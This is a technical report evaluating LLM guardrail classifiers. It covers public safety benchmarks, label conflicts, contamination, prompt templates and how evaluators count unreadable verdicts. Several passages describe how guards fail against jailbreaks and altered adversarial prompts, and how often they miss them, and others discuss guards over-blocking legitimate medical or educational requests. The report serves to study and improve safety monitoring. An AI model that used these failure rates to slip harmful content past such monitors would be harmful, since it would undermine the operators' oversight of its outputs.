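# Evaluating LLM guardrail models: public safety benchmarks, and accuracy against inference cost in full and lightweight versions

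## What a guardrail model does and how it can be wrong

A guardrail model, or guard, is a classifier that checks whether the text going into or coming out of a large language model is harmful. In this report, the language model that answers the user is called the main model. The guard outputs a verdict, usually "safe" or "unsafe", often with the name of the rule that the text breaks. The software around it then uses the verdict to let the message through or block it.

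Developers train main models to refuse harmful requests, but that training sometimes fails, so a guard gives the operator of a product a second check. Guards range from about a hundred million parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) to 120 billion, and a larger guard costs the operator more for every message it reads. Many guard developers therefore release a full model and one or more lightweight models for high volume or small devices. Developers and operators mostly measure how much less accurate the lightweight model is by using public safety benchmarks, which are collections of prompts and replies already labeled harmful or harmless.

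### Where the guard sits

An operator can put a guard before the main model, after it, or in both places. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which the benchmarking firm produced in partnership with the guard maker NVIDIA, describes the uses of each position. An input guard stops jailbreaks (prompts written to talk the main model out of its safety training) and attempts to extract personal data. It also saves money, because the main model never runs on a blocked request. An output guard catches some of what the input guard misses, especially harmful answers to innocent-looking requests.

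Input and output checks also differ in how much delay they add for the user. An operator can often run the input check alongside the main model, which adds little noticeable delay, but an output check may require holding back text until the guard has checked it. Some guards score the prompt and the reply in a single call. This saves a run of the guard, but the verdict on the prompt arrives only after the main model has generated the reply.

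Prompt classification means judging what the user wrote, and response classification means judging what the assistant answered. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) treated these as separate tasks in *Llama Guard*, the paper that introduced Meta's guard of that name, and knew of no earlier work that did. They reasoned that users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly provide it, so the same topic carries different risks on each side. In their example, a user asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. inclusionAI's *SingGuard*, the model card for a guard from the Chinese company Ant Group, gives the reverse example, in which a request for bomb-making instructions counts as unsafe but the exchange where the assistant declines it counts as safe.

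Such splits are common enough to show up in training data. Meta's red team, staff whose job is to probe models for weaknesses, labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and replies for Llama Guard and found 6,769 harmful prompts and 7,447 harmful replies. At least 678 of the harmful replies must therefore follow a harmless prompt. (Meta generated the replies on purpose as a mix of cooperation and refusal, so the figure does not tell anyone how often this happens in ordinary use.)

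A guard usually needs the prompt to judge the reply. Under Llama Guard's rules, when a user hints at self-harm, any reply without a link to health resources is inappropriate, even if it is entirely supportive. Without the prompt, a guard might classify that supportive reply as acceptable.

Opinions differ on how strictly to filter prompts when replies are also checked. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, describes two approaches. "Trust-but-verify" lets borderline prompts through in the expectation that the main model will answer them safely, while "prevent-at-source" blocks them even if the answer might have been harmless. The Qwen team hypothesizes that this difference explains why public datasets disagree more about prompts than about replies.

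### Three forms of guard

Most current guards are language models that write their verdict. Llama Guard set the pattern. Its input has four parts:

- a numbered list of harm categories, with a description of what each one allows and forbids
- an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's
- the conversation itself
- the format that the answer must take.

The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe". If it writes "unsafe", it adds a second line with the codes of the categories that the text violates. Each word is a single token, the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, so an operator can use the probability of that first token as a score and compare it with a threshold. The same model can classify both prompts and replies because only the wording of the instruction changes.

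Later guards of this kind differ mainly in how much text they generate. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from Alibaba-AAIG, takes the verdict from the first token and generates an explanation only if the operator wants one. *SingGuard* (2026) describes three modes. The fast mode gives a verdict and a category. The slow mode works through the operator's rules one at a time before answering. The hybrid mode stops after the first word if its probability is high enough, and otherwise continues with the slow procedure. A guard takes longer to give a verdict with an explanation than a verdict alone because it has to generate more text.

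A guard can also classify text without generating any. As a language model reads, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, which it normally uses to predict the next token. A classification head is a small extra layer that instead turns the hidden state into probabilities over a fixed list of labels. Qwen3Guard has a generative version and a Stream version, which uses separate classification heads for prompts and replies. Each head multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix, normalises the result, and passes it through further matrices to get one set of probabilities for severity (safe, controversial or unsafe) and another for the harm category.

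The reply head runs on every token as the main model produces it, so the operator can cut off a reply partway through. A guard that writes its verdict would have to reread the growing reply for every check. However, the head must classify sentences before they are finished. To avoid stopping a reply because of a single misclassified token, the Qwen team flags a reply only when two tokens in a row are classified as unsafe or controversial.

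The smallest guards are encoders, networks that read a whole text at once and return a label but cannot generate text. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) includes three of them, with between 110 million and 270 million parameters. They need little compute, but each detects only the kinds of harm its training labels covered. MetaHateBERT, for example, detects only hate speech. An operator who wants to add a rule has to retrain an encoder, whereas a guard that takes its rules as text can be given a new one without retraining, though it may not apply it correctly.

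### Guards in use in late 2026

Before Llama Guard appeared in December 2023, developers could reuse tools built for moderating online posts, such as the Perspective API. Inan and colleagues objected that these tools enforced a fixed policy (the rules defining what counts as harmful) and did not distinguish the user from the assistant. Meta built Llama Guard on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the smallest available, partly to keep running costs down. In 2025, Qwen3Guard added a middle label, "controversial", and token-by-token checking. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (October 2025) describes two open-weight models that reason from whatever policy the operator supplies.

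The table gives the sizes of the main model families in billions of parameters (B). Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4 as its latest safeguard model, and IBM describes Granite Guardian 4.1 as its own latest. The SingGuard sizes come from *Sing-Guard*, inclusionAI's collection of downloadable models on Hugging Face.

| Family | Maker | Sizes | Source for the sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
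| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba (Qwen team) | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | 8B (text version) | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12B | Meta |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 2B, 9B, 27B | Harsh and colleagues; *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | IBM | 8B | Artificial Analysis; IBM |
| Nemotron guards | NVIDIA | 4B (Content Safety Reasoning), 8B (Safety Guard v3) | Artificial Analysis |
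| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20B, 120B | OpenAI |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Alibaba-AAIG | 0.6B, 8B | *YuFeng-XGuard* |
| SingGuard | Ant Group | 0.8B, 2B, 4B, 8B | inclusionAI |

NVIDIA also offers Nemotron 3 and Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, which Artificial Analysis lists without a parameter count. Llama Guard 4 and SingGuard accept images as well as text.

"Lightweight" means different sizes in different model families. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model has 20B parameters, more than any other model in the table except the largest ShieldGemma and the 120B gpt-oss-safeguard. The full Qwen3Guard would count as small next to either gpt-oss-safeguard model.

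### Right and wrong verdicts

A guard that sorts prompts into two groups can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. "Positive" here means harmful, or flagged as harmful, which takes some getting used to. Suppose an operator runs a guard on 100 prompts, of which 20 are harmful. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Guard flags the prompt | Guard passes the prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful prompts** | 16 true positives | 4 false negatives | 20 |
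| **Harmless prompts** | 8 false positives | 72 true negatives | 80 |
| **Total** | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Four measures can be calculated from the table. TP, FP, TN and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

- Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 16 / 20 = 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful: TP / (TP + FP) = 16 / 24, or about 67%.
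- The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the guard flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 8 / 80 = 10%. Some evaluations report specificity instead, the share of harmless prompts that the guard lets through, which here is 90%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In terms of counts this is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 32 / 44, or about 73%.

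Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both get worse when the guard flags harmless prompts. With the same 8 mistakes, a reviewer reading the flagged prompts finds that a third of them are harmless, while ordinary users have only a tenth of their harmless prompts flagged.

Recall alone can be misleading, because a guard can reach 100% by flagging all 100 prompts, even though its precision is then only 20%. The ordinary average of the two would be 60%, but F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower number, so it is 33%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can be high even for a guard that misses every harmful prompt. The guard in the table has an accuracy of 88%, and one that passes everything would still reach 80%.

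All of this assumes that the labels in the left-hand column are correct. Someone labeled 20 prompts as harmful under a particular policy, and a guard trained on a different policy will be marked wrong on prompts where the two policies disagree.

The table also does not show some failures. A guard may flag a bomb-making request for the wrong reason, such as hate speech, and a two-way count still records a true positive. A guard that writes its verdict may also produce text that the surrounding software cannot read. The SingGuard model card warns operators to prepare for a garbled first line, a missing answer or a category that is not in the policy. Operators must decide whether to block or allow a message when the verdict is unreadable. Evaluators must decide how to count these verdicts, and Harsh and colleagues exclude them.

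### What each error costs

The harm from a false negative depends on where it happens. If the guard misses a harmful prompt, the main model may still refuse, and if the model answers, an output guard may catch the reply. If the output guard misses a harmful reply, the reply reaches the user. Someone in a crisis may then read instructions for self-harm, or someone planning a crime may get working advice, and the operator is accountable.

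A false positive first harms a user who did nothing wrong. *SingGuard* lists medical, artistic, educational and security-research material as legitimate content that a guard may over-block, meaning that the guard flags it only because it sounds dangerous. For example, a nurse who asks about a lethal dose gets no answer. False positives also hurt the operator, because people stop using a product that refuses their legitimate requests. When the guard blocks a good reply, the operator has also already paid to generate it.

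Harsh and colleagues consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm, and they rank guards by recall. That seems right for a product where a single miss is unacceptable, but it goes too far as a general rule, because a guard that flags everything would rank first. Artificial Analysis leaves the choice to the operator. It says clinical tools and child-safety systems should favour recall, even if that means more false alarms, while consumer chat and creative tools can allow a few misses to avoid blocking harmless content.

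If users send a million harmless prompts a day, a guardrail model with a 1% false positive rate wrongly blocks 10,000 of them.

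## The public test sets: what they contain, who labelled them, and what models have already seen

Guard developers mostly test their models on the same dozen public sets, and many also train on data from the same sources. A guard's score therefore depends partly on whose labels the evaluator used and how much of the test material was in the guard's training data.

### What the main sets contain

ToxicChat consists of prompts that people typed into a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna. The research group LMSYS collected the prompts, and human annotators labelled them for toxicity and jailbreaking. The test portion has about 5,100 prompts, roughly 7% of them toxic according to Artificial Analysis. A guard's recall on ToxicChat is therefore calculated from about 350 prompts, and its false-positive rate from the other 4,700 or so.

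XSTest has the narrower purpose of measuring over-blocking. Röttger and colleagues wrote its 450 prompts by hand. The 250 harmless ones contain words that often appear in dangerous requests, and the 200 harmful ones would expose a guard that avoids over-blocking by flagging nothing. OR-Bench, from Cui and colleagues, also measures over-blocking.

WildGuardTest, from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), has about 1,725 items, some written by people and some synthetic. It has separate labels for whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal, so an evaluator can use it for both prompt and response classification without applying a prompt's label to a reply or a reply's label to a prompt.

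The table lists the test sets that guard papers use most. The last two columns give the lowest and highest F1, in percent, among the thirteen guards that Alibaba-AAIG compared in *YuFeng-XGuard*. A dash means Alibaba-AAIG did not use the set for that task.

| Set | What it contains | F1 on prompts | F1 on replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | Text for testing content moderation, from OpenAI | 65.8–81.1 | – |
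| ToxicChat | Real user prompts with human labels | 42.6–81.9 | – |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Prompts that test basic harm detection | 95.7–100 | – |
| XSTest | Hand-written prompts, 44% harmful | 82.8–94.8 | 35.2–92.6 |
| OR-Bench | Prompts that test for over-blocking | 5.8–41.9 | – |
| Aegis | NVIDIA's first guard dataset (2024) | 72.2–89.6 | – |
| Aegis 2.0 | Its successor (2025), with prompts and replies | 71.5–87.3 | 64.7–86.5 |
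| BeaverTails | Pairs of questions and answers across most major kinds of harm | – | 67.7–86.6 |
| SafeRLHF | Replies, from a team that overlaps with that of BeaverTails | – | 70.0–95.1 |
| WildGuardTest | Human-written and synthetic prompts and replies | 52.9–88.5 | 39.5–78.3 |
| PolyGuard's prompts | Prompts and replies in many languages, with labels for both | 47.2–86.6 | 41.0–79.2 |
| RTP-LX | Text in many languages for testing toxicity detection | 41.7–84.8 | 63.3–88.4 |

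The ranges cannot be compared across rows, because F1 also depends on the share of harmful items in a set. Within a row, the range gives some idea of how well the set separates guards. SimpleSafetyTests hardly separates them any more, since every guard scores above 95 on it, including several that do badly elsewhere.

Hand-written test sets are careful but small. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *POLY-GUARD* that XSTest and similar sets stay at a few hundred examples because people have to annotate them. They also find that larger sets such as ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation and BeaverTails lack harmless examples that are hard enough to make a guard flag them wrongly. An operator worried about over-blocking therefore has to rely on small sets, where a handful of prompts can change how guards rank. On XSTest, each harmful prompt that a guard misses lowers its recall by half a percentage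 point.

### Why labels conflict

Developers who build test sets start from different lists of harms. The prompt template that NVIDIA publishes for its 8B Safety Guard has 23 categories, including profanity, copyright and "unauthorized advice". The broad policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for guards that need one covers nine kinds of harm and leaves out all three. It gives a romance scene between consenting adults as an example of safe content, while NVIDIA's list has a category called simply "Sexual". Someone labelling the same thousand prompts under both policies would therefore label some of them differently.

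The lists differ further between countries. *CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its test set on Chinese regulations. Its 31 categories include violations of core socialist values and commercial non-compliance, which developers had little reason to cover when training guards for English-speaking markets. Llama Guard 3 (8B) reached an F1 of 44.5 on this set. That score is much more useful to an operator in China than to one elsewhere.

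Test sets that cover the same harm may use different thresholds for labelling content harmful. Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", helps show this, because an evaluator can count it as harmful (strict mode) or safe (loose mode) without changing the guard's verdicts. In Alibaba-AAIG's comparison, switching from loose to strict mode raises the 8B model's F1 from 81.8 to 88.7 on Aegis prompts but lowers it from 81.3 to 63.7 on ToxicChat. Much borderline content is evidently labelled harmful in Aegis and harmless in ToxicChat, although the small number of toxic prompts in ToxicChat makes the fall steeper.

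On RTP-LX, strict mode raises the 8B model's score from 48.9 to 84.8 for prompts but lowers it from 87.1 to 78.9 for replies, so no single setting would suit both halves of that set, let alone all twelve sets.

Annotators also disagree when they apply the same policy, and the final label usually doesn't show this. Yu and colleagues had four language models vote on whether each item was safe, with a fifth to break ties. An item that split the models three to one got the same label as one on which all four agreed. Some sets leave items unresolved. Artificial Analysis dropped the rows in WildGuardTest that had no usable label and scored 1,699 of the roughly 1,725 items.

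Evaluators introduce another error when they apply a label for a whole exchange to the prompt alone. If a harmless question gets a dangerous answer, the evaluator wrongly penalises a guard that reads only the question and classifies it as safe. Alibaba-AAIG dealt with this in its training data by splitting each joint label into separate labels for the prompt and the reply.

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that detects attacks in incoming text. During development, the model reached an F1 of about 0.95 on most data sources but only about 0.65 on BeaverTails. The paper attributes the lower score to the limits of small networks, but the labels may explain it. BeaverTails consists of questions with answers, and if the model was given only the questions, some of the labels would have described text that was not in its input.

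Alibaba-AAIG found such conflicts when it merged training data from many public sources and had a large language model relabel all of it under the categories of S-Eval, another public test set. Some samples changed from safe to unsafe or the other way round. The developers removed some of these samples and gave a figure of about 10% of the data, but it is unclear whether that is the share that changed or the share they removed.

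That figure is a rough guide at best, because it concerns training data and some of the flips may be the relabelling model's mistakes. But test sets often come from the same sources as training sets and are labelled in the same way. If one label in ten contradicted an operator's policy, a guard that applied the policy perfectly would still get only 90% accuracy. A difference of two or three points between guards could then come entirely from how closely each guard's policy matches the labels.

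### Attempts at a common test

Each developer chooses which test sets to use, so two published averages are often based on different tests. In 2024, Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sanchez made an early attempt to fix this with GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets that they used to compare 13 models. If every guard model is tested on the same collection, developers can no longer pick the sets on which their own model does best.

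Combining datasets in one benchmark does not make their labels consistent, though. Kang and colleagues object that GuardBench inherits the weaknesses of the datasets it combines and does not sort its items finely by field of use. Averaging over the 40 datasets scores every model the same way, but because the datasets were labelled under different policies, the average does not correspond to any policy an operator could adopt.

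Kang and colleagues started from written rules instead. (Their benchmark, Poly-Guard, is unrelated to the multilingual PolyGuard set in the table above, which comes from Kumar and colleagues.) They built it in four steps:

- A software agent collected more than 150 policy documents from eight fields, among them finance, law, education and social media.
- GPT-4o extracted over 1,000 specific rules and grouped them into more than 400 risk categories.
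- Language models with weak safety training wrote examples that break a given rule, and the researchers then had each one rewritten into a harmless example on the same topic.
- The researchers turned the examples into statements, questions and conversations, and added versions altered to get past a guard.

The resulting test set has more than 100,000 items. Each label refers to a rule in a published document, so an operator who disagrees with a label can look up the rule and decide whether it applies. The harmless rewrites also fill a gap that Kang and colleagues found in other test sets, because a guard cannot tell the two items in a pair apart by topic.

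Scores for the 19 guards tested varied widely by field. Llama Guard 4 reached an F1 of 65.9 on posts in online communities but 5.3 on items based on the EU AI Act. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety scored 20.2 on social media messaging and zero on finance. The low scores probably reflect categories missing from the guards' training more than errors within the categories they cover. For example, a guard trained to detect violence and hate has not been trained to flag insider trading.

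They also found that the guards averaged 70% precision but only 48% recall on social media items, so they missed harmful content more often than the attention given to over-blocking would suggest. Most guards did better on conversations than on single messages (13 of 14 on cybersecurity items), which suggests that tests that use isolated prompts understate what some guards can do.

Kang and colleagues also tested altered versions of harmful items that five of the strongest guards had all caught. WildGuard missed 20% of the altered items and the 5B Granite Guardian missed 93%, although both had caught all the originals.

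Poly-Guard has its own weaknesses. Its labels depend on a language model having followed its instructions, and synthetic requests may not resemble what users type. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the policies come from Western institutions and global platforms. Half of the items are unsafe, compared with 7% in ToxicChat.

### Guards tested on familiar material

Many public sets come with a training portion and a test portion. Developers can legitimately train on one and test on the other because the items differ, but both portions usually share sources, style and annotators. A guard trained on the training portion has therefore already learned what those annotators count as unsafe, which gives it an advantage over guards trained on other data.

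Evaluators can measure the advantage by leaving a whole dataset out of training and testing on it. Neves and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Fomin, *When Benchmarks Lie*, which compared this method with ordinary train-test splits for detectors of malicious prompts. The ordinary splits inflated results by up to 8.4 points of AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful item higher than a random harmless one.

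YuFeng-XGuard is a clear example of shared origin. S-Eval provided its harm categories and a key part of its training data, and S-Eval is also one of its test sets. On S-Eval replies the 8B model scores 91.1, while Qwen3Guard-8B scores 78.5 in strict mode and 62.9 in loose mode. This one set decides who comes first. YuFeng-XGuard-8B has the highest average over the seven sets of replies, at 85.7 against 82.6 for Qwen3Guard-8B in loose mode. Without S-Eval, Qwen3Guard-8B leads by 85.9 to 84.9. (One of the remaining sets, called Think, comes from the Qwen team, but removing that as well does not change the order.)

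Memorised items are probably not the main reason for the advantage. Alibaba-AAIG also tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, using as its policy the annotation rules written for YuFeng-XGuard's training data. It scored 86.9 on S-Eval replies, better than every guard except the two YuFeng-XGuard models, but was near the bottom on Aegis 2.0 replies. Access to the rules behind the labels seems to help a great deal, even when a guard's developer did not build it around S-Eval.

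Training on a set does not guarantee the best score on it either. YuFeng-XGuard's developers also trained on BeaverTails, but their 8B model scores 83.7 on the BeaverTails replies, below Qwen3Guard-8B in both of its modes.

Developers often publish a guard and a test set together, as with several sets in the table. AI2 made WildGuard and WildGuardTest, Kumar and colleagues made a PolyGuard guard and the PolyGuard prompts, and NVIDIA made Aegis. In Alibaba-AAIG's comparison, NVIDIA's 4B reasoning guard has the best F1 on Aegis 2.0 prompts and ties for first on Aegis, although six other entries have higher averages. WildGuard and PolyGuard have less of an advantage on their own developers' sets. Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode narrowly beats WildGuard on WildGuardTest prompts and PolyGuard on PolyGuard's prompts.

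CHILLGuard shows how hard it is to tell whether a guard is better than its rivals or was just trained on data similar to the test. Yu and colleagues used the same procedure to make its training set of about 405,000 samples and its test set of about 52,000, and the same models voted on the labels. They state that the two sets do not overlap. On this test, their 8B guard scores 89.8 and Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode scores 77.4. On a Chinese version of PolyGuard's prompts, the lead over Qwen3Guard shrinks from 12 points to under 5, and PolyGuard's own guard scores highest.

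CHILLGuard also leads Qwen3Guard on two test sets that other teams made, by about 18 points on ChineseSafe and 15 on SafetyPrompts. On Yu and colleagues' own test, training on data from the same procedure was not enough by itself to produce the lead. A version of the 8B guard trained only on their original training set scored 78.9, barely more than Qwen3Guard, and the rest of the gain came from further rounds of training on rewritten, harder prompts. An operator in China therefore has good reason to take the result seriously.

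### Young's comparison of public and new prompts

Contamination is a more serious problem than shared style. If test items or near copies of them were in a model's training data, a good score may reflect memorization. Developers can check for exact duplicates, but the language model underneath a guard may have been trained on a public test set from the web before it became a guard.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, looked for signs of this by comparing how ten guards performed on 1,300 public prompts and on 145 prompts written for the study. The public prompts came from JailbreakBench (a test set of harmful and harmless requests), two collections of known jailbreaks, and harmless conversations from the OpenAssistant project.

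Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Of the nine guards for which Young gives both figures, Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) dropped the least, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that contamination may make benchmark scores misleading, and that developers should judge guards mainly by how well they generalise.

However, the two groups of prompts also differ in their mix of labels. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 (93%) are labelled "refuse", compared with 800 of the 1,300 public prompts (62%) by Young's totals. A guard that rarely flags anything gets most harmless prompts right, but the new group contains very few of them. Its accuracy would therefore be lower on the new prompts even if it detected harm equally well in both groups.

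Young's published percentages are detailed enough to correct for this. The next table shows, for six of the guards, the estimated share of harmful prompts flagged in each group. The estimates are ranges because Young does not give separate results for the ten harmless new prompts.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts flagged, public | Harmful prompts flagged, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
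| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The correction removes almost all of the 26-point drop for Llama Guard 3 (8B), which caught about a fifth of the harmful public prompts and about the same share of the new ones. It also removes most of ShieldGemma's drop. It changes very little for Qwen3Guard-8B and Granite Guardian 3.3, so these guards really were much worse at flagging the new prompts than the public ones.

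The remaining drop could have causes other than memorisation. Young wrote the new prompts to be difficult, and acknowledges a possible bias towards kinds of attack expected to succeed. No guard in the table flagged much more than half of the new prompts, as would be expected if they were simply harder. That includes guards that did poorly on the public prompts and so show little sign of having memorised them.

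Some of the labels are also disputable. Young's eight named categories of new prompts add up to 135, the number labelled "refuse", so the ten "boundary cases" must carry that label too. One of the samples is a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, which is ordinary safety advice. Another category includes a customer who asks for a refund after the deadline because a grandmother has died. A shop may want to refuse that request, but few safety policies would call it harmful, so a guard that passes it is arguably right.

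Young reports that the annotators agreed closely on the new prompts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. This shows that the annotators applied the same standard, but the developers of the ten guards may not have shared it.

Two results by category also bear on the contamination theory. The ten guards had a combined error rate of 97% on the new prompts in the hardest category, but that category has only 28 prompts. Their error rate was about 55% to 57% on the two collections of known jailbreaks, one of which dates from 2022 and 2023. If guards had generally memorised public attacks, they should have done better on those collections. On the plainer requests in JailbreakBench, error rates were between 9% and 28%.

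Some of the error comes from guards answering the prompt as a chatbot would, instead of judging whether it is harmful. NVIDIA's 8B Safety Guard did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%. This is a fault in a guard, but an operator who blocks a message whenever the verdict is unreadable would still stop the prompt.

Young concedes that the comparison cannot prove contamination, and lists other possible explanations: a change in the kind of prompt, overfitting to a style, and real differences in ability. With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, which is too small to explain Qwen3Guard's drop but matters for the guards with small gaps.

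Operators who expect new kinds of attack would do better to compare guards' recall and false positives on the new prompts than to compare how far their scores drop between old and new prompts. Young relies too heavily on the drop in suggesting that Granite Guardian 3.2 or the 1B Llama Guard 3 may suit these operators. Both flag about half of the harmful prompts, new or old, but they also fail to pass about a third of the harmless ones. Their scores drop less mainly because they were lower to begin with.

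A cleaner experiment would match each public prompt with a new one that is on the same topic, equally explicit and labelled under the same policy. A large drop in accuracy from the public prompts to the new ones would then be much stronger evidence of memorisation.

### A perfect score and a zero

Neves and colleagues report the most extreme case. The detector protectai-v2, which has 184 million parameters, got an F1 of 1.000 on 50 synthetic items that a language model had generated for their project, but 0.000 on 200 JailbreakBench prompts that they describe as unseen by all the detectors. They take this as evidence that protectai-v2 had memorised public attacks, since the 50 items partly overlap with public data.

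Neves and colleagues list the F1 of zero as the best over all possible thresholds, which cannot be right. Half of the JailbreakBench prompts are harmful, so a threshold low enough to flag everything would give an F1 of 0.67. The zero probably comes from one fixed threshold at which the detector flagged almost nothing. The detector's AUC on the same prompts was 0.60, which is poor but better than the 0.50 of random guessing.

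The two tests also involve different tasks. The 50 items include attempts to override a model's instructions, while JailbreakBench consists of plain requests, both harmful and harmless. A detector built to find attacks may not flag a direct request for a phishing email. The change of task could therefore explain much of the sharp drop in score, though memorization may still have contributed to the perfect score.

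The F1 of GuardNet, their own detector, also fell, from 0.92 on the 50 items to 0.71 on JailbreakBench, where it flagged 85% of the harmful prompts and 53% of the harmless ones. Flagging every prompt would have scored only slightly lower, at 0.67.

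## How a verdict is obtained: instructions, policy and threshold

The evaluator first inserts the test prompt into a template, a fixed text that contains the guard's instructions. The guard also needs a policy, which it either learned in training or receives in the template. It then outputs text or a probability, which the evaluator's software converts to "harmful" or "safe". Evaluators can make different choices at each step, so they can get different scores from the same guard on the same prompts.

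An example in *YuFeng-XGuard* shows each step from instructions to verdict. A seller asks for three marketing points for a mousetrap, stressing that it can also catch weasels. The guard's template lists 29 codes, one for "safe" and 28 for kinds of harm, and instructs the guard to choose the one that fits best. None of the 28 plainly covers a weasel trap, but the online shop in the example has added its own category for prohibited goods, including hunting tools. The guard outputs the code for that category with a probability of 0.67. In its tests, Alibaba-AAIG flags a prompt when this probability reaches 0.5, so the request counts as harmful. The request would pass at 0.8, the threshold Alibaba-AAIG uses for replies.

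### Seven templates for the same guards

Templates differ in the output they require as well as in wording. NVIDIA's 8B guard must return a small data record with separate ratings for the user and the assistant. WildGuard answers three questions, but evaluating prompts requires only the first. Granite Guardian writes "yes" or "no" between two tags.

Young tested how much the template matters by running five guards on all 1,445 prompts under each of seven templates: one from each guard's family, one from a guard called PromptGuard, and a minimal generic one. The table gives accuracy in percent.

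| Guard | Own template | Lowest | Highest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.8 | 85.8 | 86.8 | 1.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 81.1 | 81.1 | 82.3 | 1.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 60.2 | 59.1 | 62.4 | 3.3 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard (8B) | 60.4 | 54.3 | 61.1 | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 63.2 | 48.6 | 69.3 | 20.7 |

None of the five guards did best with its own template, but for the first two the differences are too small to mean much. Young sampled the guards' outputs with a little randomness, and the main results, which presumably came from each guard's own template, differ from the second column by up to 0.8 points.

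The template changed the ranking of the three weaker guards. ShieldGemma was the best of them under four templates and the worst under two.

Young concludes that the stable guards have learned what harm is, while ShieldGemma depends on a particular prompt structure. Qwen3Guard's stability may have another explanation. Its built-in chat template already contains instructions, so Artificial Analysis ran it through that template without adding any. If Young's software also applied the built-in template, the guard still received its usual instructions every time, with the other template as extra text inside them.

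About 65% of Young's prompts are labelled "refuse", so a guard that flagged everything would be 65% accurate. A template could therefore raise ShieldGemma's accuracy simply by making it flag more prompts, including harmless ones. Young reports only accuracy for this test, which is not enough to tell whether the template had this effect or made ShieldGemma better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

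### Output that the software cannot read

Young's software searched outputs for "yes" or "no", tagged scores, phrases such as "Safety: Unsafe", and finally keywords that suggested refusal or permission. In the template test, it could not find a verdict in 13% to 21% of the Nemotron guard's outputs.

How an evaluator counts these outputs can matter more than the template. In Young's main test, Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) flagged 49.9% of the harmful prompts and passed 12.5%. It passed 65.7% of the harmless prompts and flagged 25.7%. The rest, about 38% of the harmful prompts and 9% of the harmless ones, apparently produced no readable verdict. The next table gives the guard's error rates under four ways of treating the unreadable outputs.

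| Unreadable outputs | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Count as "safe" | 49.9% | 25.7% |
| Leave out | 80.0% | 28.1% |
| Count as "harmful" | 87.5% | 34.3% |
| Count as wrong | 49.9% | 34.3% |

The last row corresponds to Young's accuracy figures, but no operator would see that combination of results. Software that blocks content when the verdict is unreadable gets the results in the third row, and software that lets it through gets those in the first. Excluding unreadable verdicts, as Harsh and colleagues do, makes sense for studying how accurate a guard's readable verdicts are, but it gives this guard a recall of 80%, which no product would get from it.

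Some unreadable outputs come from the evaluator's settings. If a guard reasons before it answers, a low token limit can cut it off before it gives a verdict. Young stopped every guard after 128 tokens, while Artificial Analysis set a separate limit for each guard.

The result can also depend on whether the guard gives its verdict before or after its explanation, so an evaluator cannot assume that turning on explanations helps. Alibaba-AAIG trained a version of its guard on 2 million examples and tested it in both orders. On replies, the average F1 was 80.6 with the verdict first and 78.3 with the explanation first. After further training that rewarded correct labels, explaining first scored slightly higher, at 80.9 against 80.6.

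### Whose policy the guard applies

Some guards learn their policy in training. YuFeng-XGuard's template gives only the names of its 28 categories, and the guard learned what each name covers from training examples. Other guards take written rules with each request: gpt-oss-safeguard takes a full policy, ShieldGemma a guideline, and Granite Guardian a criterion. An evaluator testing one of these has to write or borrow the rules, so the result depends partly on the wording the evaluator chooses.

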